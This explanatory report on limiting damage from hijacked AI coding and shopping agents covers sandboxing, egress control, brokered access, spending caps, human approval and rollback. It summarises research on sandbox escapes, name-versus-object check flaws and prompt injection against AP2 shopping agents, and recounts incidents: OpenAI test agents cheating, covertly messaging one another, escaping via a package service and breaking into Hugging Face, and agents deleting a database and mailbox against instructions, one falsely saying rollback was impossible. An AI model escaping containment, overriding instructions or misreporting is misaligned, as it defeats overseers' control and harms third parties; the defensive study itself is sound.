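A coding agent works in a *workspace*, usually the project's folder. NVIDIA wants the operating system to block writes anywhere else, because some files outside the workspace run automatically, for instance when the user opens a command window. An attacker who changed one of these files could run code outside the sandbox, and that code would remain after the agent's session ended. NVIDIA also wants the agent blocked from changing its own configuration files, even inside the workspace, and says the user shouldn't be able to approve an exception. It only recommends blocking *reads* outside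 the workspace, but this may matter just as much for the shop, since the developer's laptop holds a key to the payment service.

Programs can start other programs, so the restrictions have to apply to all of them. NVIDIA recommends putting the developer's whole programming environment in the sandbox, along with every script and tool it launches. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly warns that a sandbox no longer protects completely if the agent can use a helper tool that runs outside it. A stricter sandbox can stop programs from starting others, but many tools for building software need to do so.

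*Egress control* restricts where data may go. Without it, an attacker could copy the developer's files to his own server or open a connection that lets him control her laptop. NVIDIA recommends refusing every connection except those to a short list of known addresses and those the user approves. It also recommends restricting DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, because a lookup can carry data out.

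The test environment in *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, applies such a policy. All traffic has to go through a proxy, a program that relays connections, and the proxy accepts only 205 listed domains. A firewall blocks anything that tries to bypass the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent has started. Automatic checks test the restrictions before each run, and if a required check fails, the experimenters discard the run and build a new sandbox. An operator could easily adopt these checks. However, a list of 205 domains is fairly long, and an attacker may be able to send data out through one of them.

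Secrets need their own protection. As with the shop's tokens, a program outside the sandbox can attach the payment key to approved requests, so the agent never sees it. NVIDIA also recommends managing how long a sandbox is kept, because code and secrets build up if nobody clears it.

All these restrictions depend on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can access. Containers, a popular kind of sandbox, share the kernel of the machine they run on (the host), so a program may be able to escape through a flaw in that kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel where possible. Sharing a kernel is attractive because it is fast. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a Linux sandbox that shares the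 host's kernel and adds about five milliseconds to a program's startup time.

Current models can exploit weak containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) tests models on 18 escape tasks and concludes that escape is a real risk. Each container ran inside a virtual machine so that an escape would do no damage. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the tasks deliberately contain known kinds of weakness, such as a careless setting or a kernel flaw. The test doesn't measure how many containers in everyday use have such weaknesses, but a company that runs thousands of containers has probably misconfigured a few.

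### When a check approves a name

A sandbox can also fail with every layer switched on. Commey traces many of the flaws reported in coding agents in 2025 and 2026 to a gap between the name a check approves and the object the action affects. In the shop, a manager might approve a refund for "order 512". The agent could then change the bank account attached to that order before the payment goes out, and the approval would still match the name.

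Commey finds this gap in five places.

| What the check looks at | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|
| The path of a file | The file that the computer opens when it follows the path |
| The text of a command | Everything the program does with its options |
| The files in a project | Instructions in them that git, a tool for tracking changes to code, will carry out |
| Where in the workspace the agent writes | Whether another program later runs the file |
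| The wording of an approval | What the request refers to by the time it runs |

Security engineers have known about this problem in file systems for decades. Agents make it worse because an attacker can steer an agent into creating the misleading names itself.

Commey's solution, a prototype called ZTAC, makes its decisions about objects. The agent runs in a sandbox where it can't read its own workspace, connect to the network or start a program. It can only send requests to a *broker*, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The agent might, for example, ask to read a file with a harmless name that really leads to a file of passwords.

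1. The broker checks which agent sent the request and follows the name to the password file.
2. It applies its policy to that file, and the policy requires a person's approval.
3. The reviewer sees the password file's real name, whatever name the agent used.
4. If the reviewer approves, the agent sends the request again. The broker checks that the name still leads to the same file, and only then opens it.

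The approval works once and expires after ten minutes. When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in a second sandbox built from the same policy, so the program can't read any file the agent can't.

### Seventy-four attacks by a hijacked agent

Commey's tests assume that the attacker already controls the model, the software around it and any code it writes. The attacker also knows the policy and may have planted files in the project beforehand. Commey therefore used scripts to carry out the attacks, so that a model's caution could not improve the results.

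The table shows how many attacks succeeded against three of the set-ups. The command sandbox imitates the ones that commercial coding agents use.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist of tools | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching protected files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Misusing permitted programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Leaving files for outside programs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
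| Misusing the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forging or repeating requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

The command sandbox stopped only ten more attacks than the allowlist alone. It let programs read files anywhere on the computer, and it confined the commands the agent ran but not the agent itself. ZTAC also depends on its sandbox. When Commey removed the sandbox around the agent and kept the broker, 12 attacks succeeded, including all ten in which the agent bypassed the broker.

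Commey also re-created the methods of ten publicly disclosed incidents. The allowlist stopped none of them, and the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

These results are impressive, but they come from one author's prototype, tested on that author's own attacks. The comparison also somewhat favours ZTAC, because the simpler set-ups couldn't stop the 11 attacks on requests and approvals without the checks those attacks try to defeat. Of the remaining 63 attacks, though, 45 still succeeded against the command sandbox and only two against ZTAC. Commey's command sandbox only approximates the commercial ones, and the tests assume that the operating system's own sandbox can't be broken.

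The attacks held for review could still succeed if the reviewer approved them. When Commey removed the approval step and let every sensitive request through, 18 more attacks succeeded, making 20 in all.

An operator also can't expect new attacks to produce the same failure rate of two out of 74. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC during development, and the existing attacks had exposed none of them. In one, a reviewer approved reading a harmless file, and the approval still worked after a script had made the same filename point to a file of secrets. Commey fixed all eight, but writes that extending the attack suite kept revealing new ways to disguise an object.

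ZTAC is also harder to work with. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, asking for approval eight times from a simulated reviewer who always agreed. It completed only four of seven longer jobs, while the two simpler set-ups completed all seven. The failed jobs involved creating a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and using a common git shortcut. Speed is less of a problem. A request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds, and the programs that Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer than usual. A developer wouldn't notice that delay, but she might turn the sandbox off if it stopped her build from running.

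### Files that trusted programs run later

The command sandbox stopped none of the eight attacks that left files for outside programs, because the agent did not need to break the sandbox. It wrote a file in the workspace, where it had permission to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or followed instructions in it. For example, the shop's developer might open the website's code in her editor, which might then carry out a task the agent had left there.

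*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), by researchers at the security vendor Pillar, reports the same pattern in four commercial coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every escape they reproduced, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports the objection that such flaws are hard to exploit. Pillar replies that an attacker only needs a developer to trust a malicious project, which is an everyday risk with coding agents. The objection matters less in an assume-compromise argument, which starts from an agent that has already been hijacked.

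The harm a sandboxed agent can do therefore includes whatever outside programs do with its files. NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files removes part of this risk. ZTAC goes further by requiring approval to write file types that editors and other tools are known to run, but Commey admits that somebody has to maintain the list, and a tool that isn't on it gets no protection.

The developer may also want the agent to change some of these files. If she asks it to fix the website's tests, she will run those tests, and she can't use a rule about file names to check whether they are safe. Running them in another sandbox would protect her laptop. But if she then publishes the website without reading the changes, the attacker's code could reach the shop's customers.

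### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted instructions for the agents, so this wasn't a prompt injection. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents that got stuck on tasks, some of which may have been impossible, started looking for ways to cheat.

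The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could install software through an internal package service that downloaded packages from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how the agents got out of the sandbox through this service.

By late May, agents in earlier training runs had used the service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. In early July, their activity crashed the service. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had identified and resumed its security tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were reaching the internet through the service again.

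On 9 July, two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls, a second layer of defense, then blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got past them by exploiting the package service. Between 11 and 13 July, agents took over parts of Hugging Face's systems by combining login details that people had left exposed online with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover this.

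Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they didn't examine OpenAI's response.

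A sceptic could argue that such an unusual test is weak evidence of how an ordinary hijacked agent would behave. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents responsible used an extremely large amount of reasoning effort. OpenAI also found afterwards that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

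That reduction is good news for OpenAI's customers, but it concerns what the models were inclined to do, which no longer matters once an attacker controls the agent. The break-in showed that models can now find previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. The hijacked agent may not need that ability, because an attacker could use a stronger model to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, then have the shop's agent run the program.

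The incident makes it harder to assume that containment will hold as models improve, though it doesn't show that every sandbox will fail. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

### Planning for the sandbox to fail

OpenAI concluded that engineers should never assume any single control is fully robust. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding computer cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxed code can reach. Because settings change and people make mistakes, OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these environments regularly.

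A second layer adds no protection against an attack that exploits a weakness both layers share. Suppose each of two layers fails against one attack in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in 10,000. But if both layers allow traffic to the same package service, a flaw in that service could defeat them together.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the agent's entire virtual machine, including its kernel. The paper cites an OpenAI report from October that describes several more cases of agents escaping different sandboxes during training. Its design puts the access policy, passwords and logs in a second virtual machine, and relies on the processor's hardware to isolate the two machines from each other and from their host. The agent can use files and the network only through requests to the second machine, which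 checks each one against the policy.

Airlock also limits the damage if part of this setup fails. If the agent finds another way onto the network, it still doesn't have the user's passwords. If it takes over the second machine, it can't secretly change earlier log entries, because Airlock also records them in an outside ledger that only accepts additions.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested their prototype on a development board that approximates the intended hardware. The prototype slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15 per cent, but it cut network capacity by half or more. Its security still depends on the processor, the processor's built-in software and everything in the second machine that handles the agent's requests. A flaw in any of these could let an attacker through, as the flaws in OpenAI's package service did. The guarantees also don't cover some covert channels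 or the misuse of services that the policy allows.

The shop's developer could make an escape less valuable without special hardware by running the agent on a separate computer that holds only the website's code, with no payment key and no connection to the shop's other systems. An attacker who broke out of the sandbox would then gain little access beyond what he already had inside it, although he could still tamper with the code she is about to publish.

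## Do spending limits and human approval cap the loss?

Even a perfect sandbox would let the shop's support agent pay refunds, because paying refunds is its job. The shop can cap what a hijacked agent pays out by setting a spending limit, as long as software outside the agent enforces it. Many companies also ask a person to approve risky actions. This catches some attacks, but in experiments people approve too many unwanted actions for it to cap the loss.

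### Why money is the easiest harm to limit

A £50 refund costs the shop at most £50, but nobody can say how much harm the worst possible email would do. Refunds are also all measured in money, so the payment service can keep a running total.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker, with deterministic systems (software that follows fixed rules) limiting how much any one customer can receive. It recommends giving an agent the same controls that a human should have in the same job.

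An agent works much faster than a person, though, so a limit that suits a human worker may be far too loose for it. As an invented example, suppose the shop caps each refund at £50 but sets no daily cap, and the payment service accepts a refund every ten seconds. A hijacked agent could issue 8,640 refunds a day, worth £432,000. A daily cap of £1,000 would stop it for the day after 20 refunds, which would take a little over three minutes.

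| Limit | Example | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | £50 for each refund | Ask for another refund |
| Per period | £1,000 a day | Come back tomorrow |
| Per recipient | £100 a day for each customer | Use more customer accounts |
| Per account | A refund account that holds £2,000 | Empty it, and wait for somebody to top it up |

Limits per recipient are easy to misjudge. According to documentation from Dakota, a payment provider, each new recipient gets a separate budget, so adding recipients raises the total an agent can spend even if nobody changes an amount. Dakota therefore refuses to add a recipient unless the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments.

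The shop has the same problem if its agent has several ways to give money away. Separate £1,000 daily caps on refunds, gift cards and discount codes allow a loss of £3,000 a day. If the shop runs two copies of the agent and counts each one separately, the loss could be £6,000. To limit the total to £1,000, the shop needs a single count that covers every tool and every copy, and that count must include each payment before the next one is checked. Otherwise, two refunds of £50 could arrive together when the total is £950, and both would pass.

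A cap also lets the attacker block refunds for honest customers. Once he has used up the day's £1,000, they have to wait until the next day or until staff step in.

### Signed limits for shopping agents

When an agent shops for a customer, the merchant and the payment companies need to know what spending limit she agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets her sign that limit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how she signs a *mandate*, a digital record that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. She approves it on a screen run by software that contains no language model.

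If the customer is present, she approves the finished purchase. If she plans to be away, she signs an *open* mandate containing her limits, and the agent later signs a *closed* mandate for a particular purchase. The merchant and payment companies use deterministic code to check the purchase against her limits.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* can set an amount range for each payment, a budget for the total, and a recurrence rule for how often the agent may pay. It can also list the permitted recipients and the cards or accounts the agent may use, but these lists don't set a separate cap for each recipient, card or account. The definition of an amount range calls for a whole number of cents, but the example beside it is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes a limit in cents and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too large.

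AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and says developers must therefore treat every model and agent as a potential attacker. The limits are supposed to keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded".

But a hijacked agent could try to make several purchases under one mandate at the same time. AP2 requires the agent to wait until one purchase has been rejected before signing another, but a hijacked agent can ignore that rule. Payment companies "MAY" reject overlapping purchases, but they don't have to. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, therefore make it a security requirement that reuse of a mandate stays within all its cumulative limits. If ten purchases could go through together, a shop customer with a $200 limit per purchase could lose up to $2,000.

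Card networks are working on agent payments too. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces a record of what the customer authorised. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes it as evidence for settling disputes after a payment, and the record doesn't prevent the payment.

### What happened when researchers attacked AP2

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent that followed an early version of AP2 and asked it for basketball shoes. Instructions hidden in a product description put the attacker's product first in all ten trials. A malicious user obtained somebody else's data in two of ten other trials. The signatures were still valid because they protect a purchase from changes after approval and don't depend on why the agent chose it.

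Louck and colleagues attacked version 0.2 with text that a dishonest merchant could put in a listing. With the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use, they got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90 per cent of trials and build a false shopping cart in 56 per cent. In 73.3 per cent, they steered the agent to a more expensive product by claiming, for example, that the cheaper one had been discontinued. They reached these rates after several rounds of rewording, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32 to 90 per cent. The false product claims worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2 per cent of trials.

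The sample agent in these tests set no limits, and AP2's software finds no violation when the list of limits is empty. The high rates therefore show how easily the agent was fooled, not that its limits failed. To test the limits, Louck and colleagues filled them in and ran AP2's checks on bad purchases made by 27 models.

| What the attacker changed | Cases | Limit applied | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
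| The recipient of the payment | 634 | List of allowed recipients | All |
| The price | 534 | Ceiling at the requested price | All |
| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | Ceiling at the requested price | None |
| The product, for a more expensive one | 567 | Tight ceiling | All |

This is good evidence that a limit can cap spending even when the agent is hijacked. But the customer may still pay for something she didn't want, and if she sets a high limit, it won't block the more expensive products either. The limits also don't prevent the theft of payment details, because the agent looks those up before any mandate exists.

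The attacker may also influence the limit. In a demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The merchant says in its terms that checkout might need up to $80, so the agent drafts an $80 limit with no restriction on who receives the money. The approval screen describes the extra $30 as room for checkout costs, and the user signs. The merchant then charges $80. The limit still caps the loss, but at $30 more than the user's original maximum.

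That attack depended partly on luck, because an earlier update had weakened the part of the agent that compares limits with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues also had to build their own test system, since no complete AP2 deployment was publicly available. Nobody has yet published results on how well these limits work in ordinary use.

### Limits on things other than money

The same method works for anything software can count. Suppose the shop's web developer lets her coding agent rent cloud computers at £2 an hour each. If the cloud company limits her account to five at once, a hijacked agent can spend at most £240 a day on them. A billing alert would be much weaker, because it arrives after the agent has spent the money.

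The shop could limit customer record lookups to 400 a day, a little more than its 300 daily tickets need. An attacker with three days could then read 1,200 records instead of all 10,000. At £10 a record, this reduces the worst-case loss from £100,000 to £12,000, even if the attacker finds a way to send the records out.

A limit should count what each action affects. A limit of 200 emails a day does little if one email can have 10,000 recipients, so the mail service should count recipients. Likewise, one command can delete a whole folder, so a limit on deletions should count files.

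These limits still bound the loss less precisely than a spending cap does, because a count of twenty deleted files is the same whether they were old drafts or the shop's tax records.

### Does a person's approval count as a limit?

Even a limit of one is too high for a step that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A company can instead require a person to approve each such step, but software outside the model has to enforce the requirement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

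Yan then tested how well people use approvals that do work. In a simulation, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model handled some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action.

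| | Approve every action | Model screens actions first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, who approved nearly half. Writing rules didn't help much because people set 81 per cent of them to "ask", which postponed the decision.

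Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which carries little risk. Excluding that call, the people who reviewed every action still approved 32 per cent of the actions they hadn't requested. About a third of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. People may have been careless because no real files or money were at stake, but the task was probably easier because no attacker was trying to fool them.

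The session was also too short to show what happens after months of approvals. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. These counts don't measure how often approval fails, since people rarely report the times it works.

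NVIDIA rejects letting one approval cover later actions that would break a sandbox's restrictions, writing that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control". Reusing approvals would reduce the number of requests, but if a developer approved a harmless connection, an attacker could later use the same permission.

But asking for approval every time makes fatigue worse unless the agent rarely needs to ask. NVIDIA therefore recommends letting the agent work freely on most files in its workspace, blocking the most dangerous actions outright and keeping approval for unusual cases. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that its coding agent asks for approval 84 per cent less often when it can act freely inside a sandbox. The user then depends on the sandbox being set up correctly.

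When working out the most it could lose, the shop should assume that its manager approves every request. She would still slow the attacker down. If she approved one £50 refund a minute for eight hours, the shop would lose £24,000, compared with £432,000 without her. Refusing some requests would reduce the expected loss, but the agent could keep asking. The £1,000 cap would limit the loss even if she were too tired to check the requests.

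### What the reviewer has to see

Approval helps only if the reviewer can tell what she is approving. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval request showed a command instead of its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. A hijacked agent may also influence how a request looks to the reviewer.

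For payments, Aviv and colleagues want the approval screen to show the exact maximum and to say plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict who gets paid. The software should refuse a maximum above the user's own limit, whatever reason the merchant gives. For data, OpenAI's check on web addresses sometimes shows the user the information the agent is about to send and asks her to confirm.

A reviewer may also need to see the agent's earlier actions. Twenty refunds of £50 can each look fine to a manager who sees them one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four approval screens. One links a request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence, and another lists the same facts in chronological order.

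The shop could build something similar for refunds above £50, which its agent can't issue alone. The payment service could show the manager that £200 will go to a card that didn't pay for the order, and that this is the fourth such refund today, instead of showing her a request to "approve refund for order 512".

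## Can the damage be undone?

If a hijacked agent gets past every limit and deletes something the shop needs, the shop may still be able to recover it by returning the system to a saved earlier state, which engineers call *rollback*. Rollback can reverse a lot of damage to files and settings that the shop controls, but it can't make a customer's record private again after a stranger has read it.

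Suppose the web developer's coding agent wipes the shop's product catalogue. She can restore it only if all of the following are true:

- the shop saved a copy before the damage
- the agent couldn't change or delete that copy
- somebody notices the damage before the copy expires
- restoring the copy works

A hijack makes the second condition much harder to meet, because an attacker who wants to do lasting damage will also target the backups. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend backups that nobody can alter, in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach.

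The only way to find out whether restoring works is to try it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that rollback was impossible, but he tried it and recovered the data. Both this deletion and that of a safety researcher's email, which Yan describes, were mistakes by the agent, not the result of injection. Such mistakes seem to be common. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of businesses in which 79 per cent of respondents had reversed something an agent did.

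### Reversing, compensating and neither

*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action *a* as reversible if a second action *a*⁻¹ leaves the world exactly as it was before *a*. Restoring the old version of a file usually reverses an edit in this sense. Many other actions have no exact reverse, though it is sometimes possible to compensate for their effects.

| What the agent did | What the shop can do | What may remain |
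|---|---|---|
| Changed a price on the website | Restore the old price | Orders that customers placed at the wrong price |
| Paid a false refund | Ask for the money back | The whole loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Sent a false email | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did before it arrived |
| Disclosed a customer's record | Warn the customer | The stranger's copy |

Database researchers were already working on how to make up for an action in the 1980s. A database *transaction* is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction that runs for hours holds up everyone else who needs the same data. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. If the series can't finish, the database runs *compensating transactions* to make up for the steps it has already completed. For example,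 if three steps succeed and the fourth fails, the database runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where *C*₃ compensates for *T*₃, and so on. In a holiday booking, *T*₁ might reserve a flight and *C*₁ cancel it.

Other users can see the result of each step as soon as it finishes, so compensation doesn't erase what happened. Another traveller may have been refused the last seat, and the airline may charge a cancellation fee. Compensation can also fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that Planarian, a recent system that records a compensating action for each remote change an agent makes, assumes these actions exist and succeed.

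That assumption is reasonable for an airline that accepts cancellations, but not for an attacker who has received £3,000 in refunds. The shop should therefore keep the full £3,000 in its harm bound. The other £1,200 is already the cost of correcting wrong replies, so undo doesn't reduce the support agent's £4,200 total. Undo helps much more with the coding agent, which mostly changes files.

Engineers can sometimes redesign a tool to make its actions reversible. A delete command can move files to a backup disk instead of erasing them. A mail service can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, though this helps only if staff spot the problem and cancel the message in that time.

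### How long must the copies last?

Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint (a copy of the website's files and settings) every hour, on the hour. An attacker hijacks the coding agent at 12:59, and the developer notices and stops it at 18:59. The *dwell time*, from the hijack until somebody detects and stops it, is six hours. The last clean checkpoint is from 12:00, so restoring it discards almost seven hours of work, including everything other staff did to the site that afternoon.

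If the shop keeps checkpoints for only four hours, the oldest one left at 18:59 is from 15:00. The hijacked agent had already been at work for two hours by 15:00, so no clean checkpoint is left to restore.

More generally, with checkpoints every *d* hours and a dwell time of *T* hours, recovery can discard up to *d* + *T* hours of work. To be sure of having a clean copy, the shop must keep each one for at least *d* + *T* hours. Both figures are 73 hours if checkpoints are hourly and a hijack lasts at most three days, as the shop's harm bound assumes.

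Saving more often helps only a little. A checkpoint every minute would reduce the afternoon's maximum loss from seven hours to six hours and one minute. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast checkpoint system, puts the time to save a file system with common tools at 10 to 100 milliseconds, so saving every minute would add little overhead. But most of the loss comes from the dwell time, which the shop can reduce only by detecting the hijack sooner.

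The developer also has to work out which copy is clean. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, recent snapshot systems make agents' work recoverable but don't show which files each command changed. If she can't tell when the hijack began, she may have to go back further than necessary or risk restoring the attacker's changes.

Rolling back the whole website can also undo good changes made by the developer's colleagues. If logs outside the agent's control record every change the agent made, she can reverse only those changes. That gets harder when a colleague has since built on one of them.

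### What agent tools save

Wu and colleagues examined the checkpoints in five tools for building or running agents.

| Tool | What it saves | When it saves | How long copies last by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent's messages, results and pending steps | After each round of steps | No limit |
| CrewAI | The agents' progress, results and memory | After each task | Developers can set a maximum number |
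| Hermes | Project files | Before it edits files or runs a command it recognises as destructive, once the user turns this on | 20 copies per project, with a limit on total size |
| Cline | Project files, linked to the task history | After file changes and commands | No limit |
| E2B | A whole sandbox, including running programs | When the developer's software asks | Until somebody deletes them |

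LangGraph and CrewAI don't save the project's files, so neither could restore a deleted catalogue. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 megabytes, which could easily include the catalogue's database. It also keeps only 20 copies, and how quickly it discards old ones depends on how much the agent does, not how much time passes. A busy hijacked agent could therefore push out the last clean copy long before anybody noticed.

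Some systems save a copy before each command and decide right after it runs whether to keep the result. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), the software restores the copy if the command reports an error and discards it if the command finishes normally. This is sensible protection against failed installations, but a malicious command that does what the attacker wanted also finishes normally, so the software discards the clean copy.

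*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design that runs the agent's command inside a container, reports what changed and asks an approver whether to keep the result. If the approver refuses, the agent continues from the copy saved before the command. Any damage then lasts only until the review ends, provided the approver recognises it. The design also switches off the container's network access, because a rollback can't undo anything that has left the container.

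### GoEX and the early case for undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting users undo an agent's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to check the result of an action than the code that will produce it. Their software runs the agent's action first, then lets the user keep or reverse it.

Patil and colleagues accepted that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these they proposed *damage confinement*, restricting the agent's access so that the user can tolerate the worst outcome. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. This is close to an assume-compromise argument, although they were mainly worried about unreliable models.

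GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The model can write a second command that reverses the first, or the database can hold the change open and discard it if the user objects. The first option lets other people keep using the database in the meantime, but Patil and colleagues say it comes with no guarantee. It offers very little protection after a hijack, because the attacker would write both the harmful command and the one meant to reverse it. GoEX tests the reversing command on a small imitation of the database, but the model creates that imitation too.

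If a change is left uncommitted, the database can undo it without relying on the model, so this method still works when the agent is hijacked. However, it is slower and makes other users wait. Developers can also write the reverse commands themselves in advance and limit the agent to actions that can be reversed this way. Patil and colleagues describe GoEX as a first step and report no recovery rates.

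### STRATUS and the repair of cloud systems

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undo into a group of agents that repair faults in cloud systems. One agent carries out repairs in batches of up to 20 commands, and STRATUS records the state of the system before each batch. Afterwards, it compares the severity of the fault with its severity at the start:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service agreements + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

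where the weights *w* are positive numbers. If the severity has risen or the whole system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. In one of their examples, a faulty update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

Each completed batch therefore leaves the severity no higher than before, and Chen and colleagues prove that it can never end up above its starting level. But the proof covers the system only between batches. A customer who tried to use the service while the severity was 30 would still have been affected.

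The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make this more likely, STRATUS blocks any action that has no undo and moves files to a backup disk instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, for instance when the system has interacted with outside services, and that their rules may not catch every destructive command.

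They tested the value of undo on 13 simulated cloud faults, using GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Try another repair without undoing the last | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the difference is large and plausible, since each failed repair can leave the system in a worse state for the next attempt. But these rates measure successful repair, and the agents' mistakes were unintentional. If a hijacked agent copied the customer database, none of the three terms in the formula would change unless somebody had set an alert for it, so the severity would stay the same and STRATUS would accept the batch.

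The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) says the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from software repositories and test systems. There is even less research on recovery from attacks. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature and classed only two as recovery. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Few of those could undo an effect outside the agent's own system, such as a payment.

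### When a restore does new damage

A restored agent may repeat an action because it has no record of it. Suppose the shop's agent pays a £30 refund and crashes before saving its progress. The shop restores the last checkpoint, where the refund is still on the agent's to-do list, and the agent pays it again.

Saving first doesn't solve the problem, because if the agent records the refund as paid and then crashes before paying, the restored agent skips the payment and the customer never gets the refund. Wu and colleagues built 96 small tasks involving payments, messages and changes to online resources, and forced a failure between the action and the save.

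| Order of steps | Recoveries that repeated or skipped the action |
|---|---|
| Act, then save | 90 of 96 |
| Save, then act | 93 of 96 |

These figures come from failures timed at the worst possible moment, so ordinary crashes would do much less harm. But an attacker may also be able to choose the moment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dishonest payee whose service crashed the agent after it had paid him. Duplicate payments occurred in all ten trials that restored the agent and in none of the ten runs without a restore.

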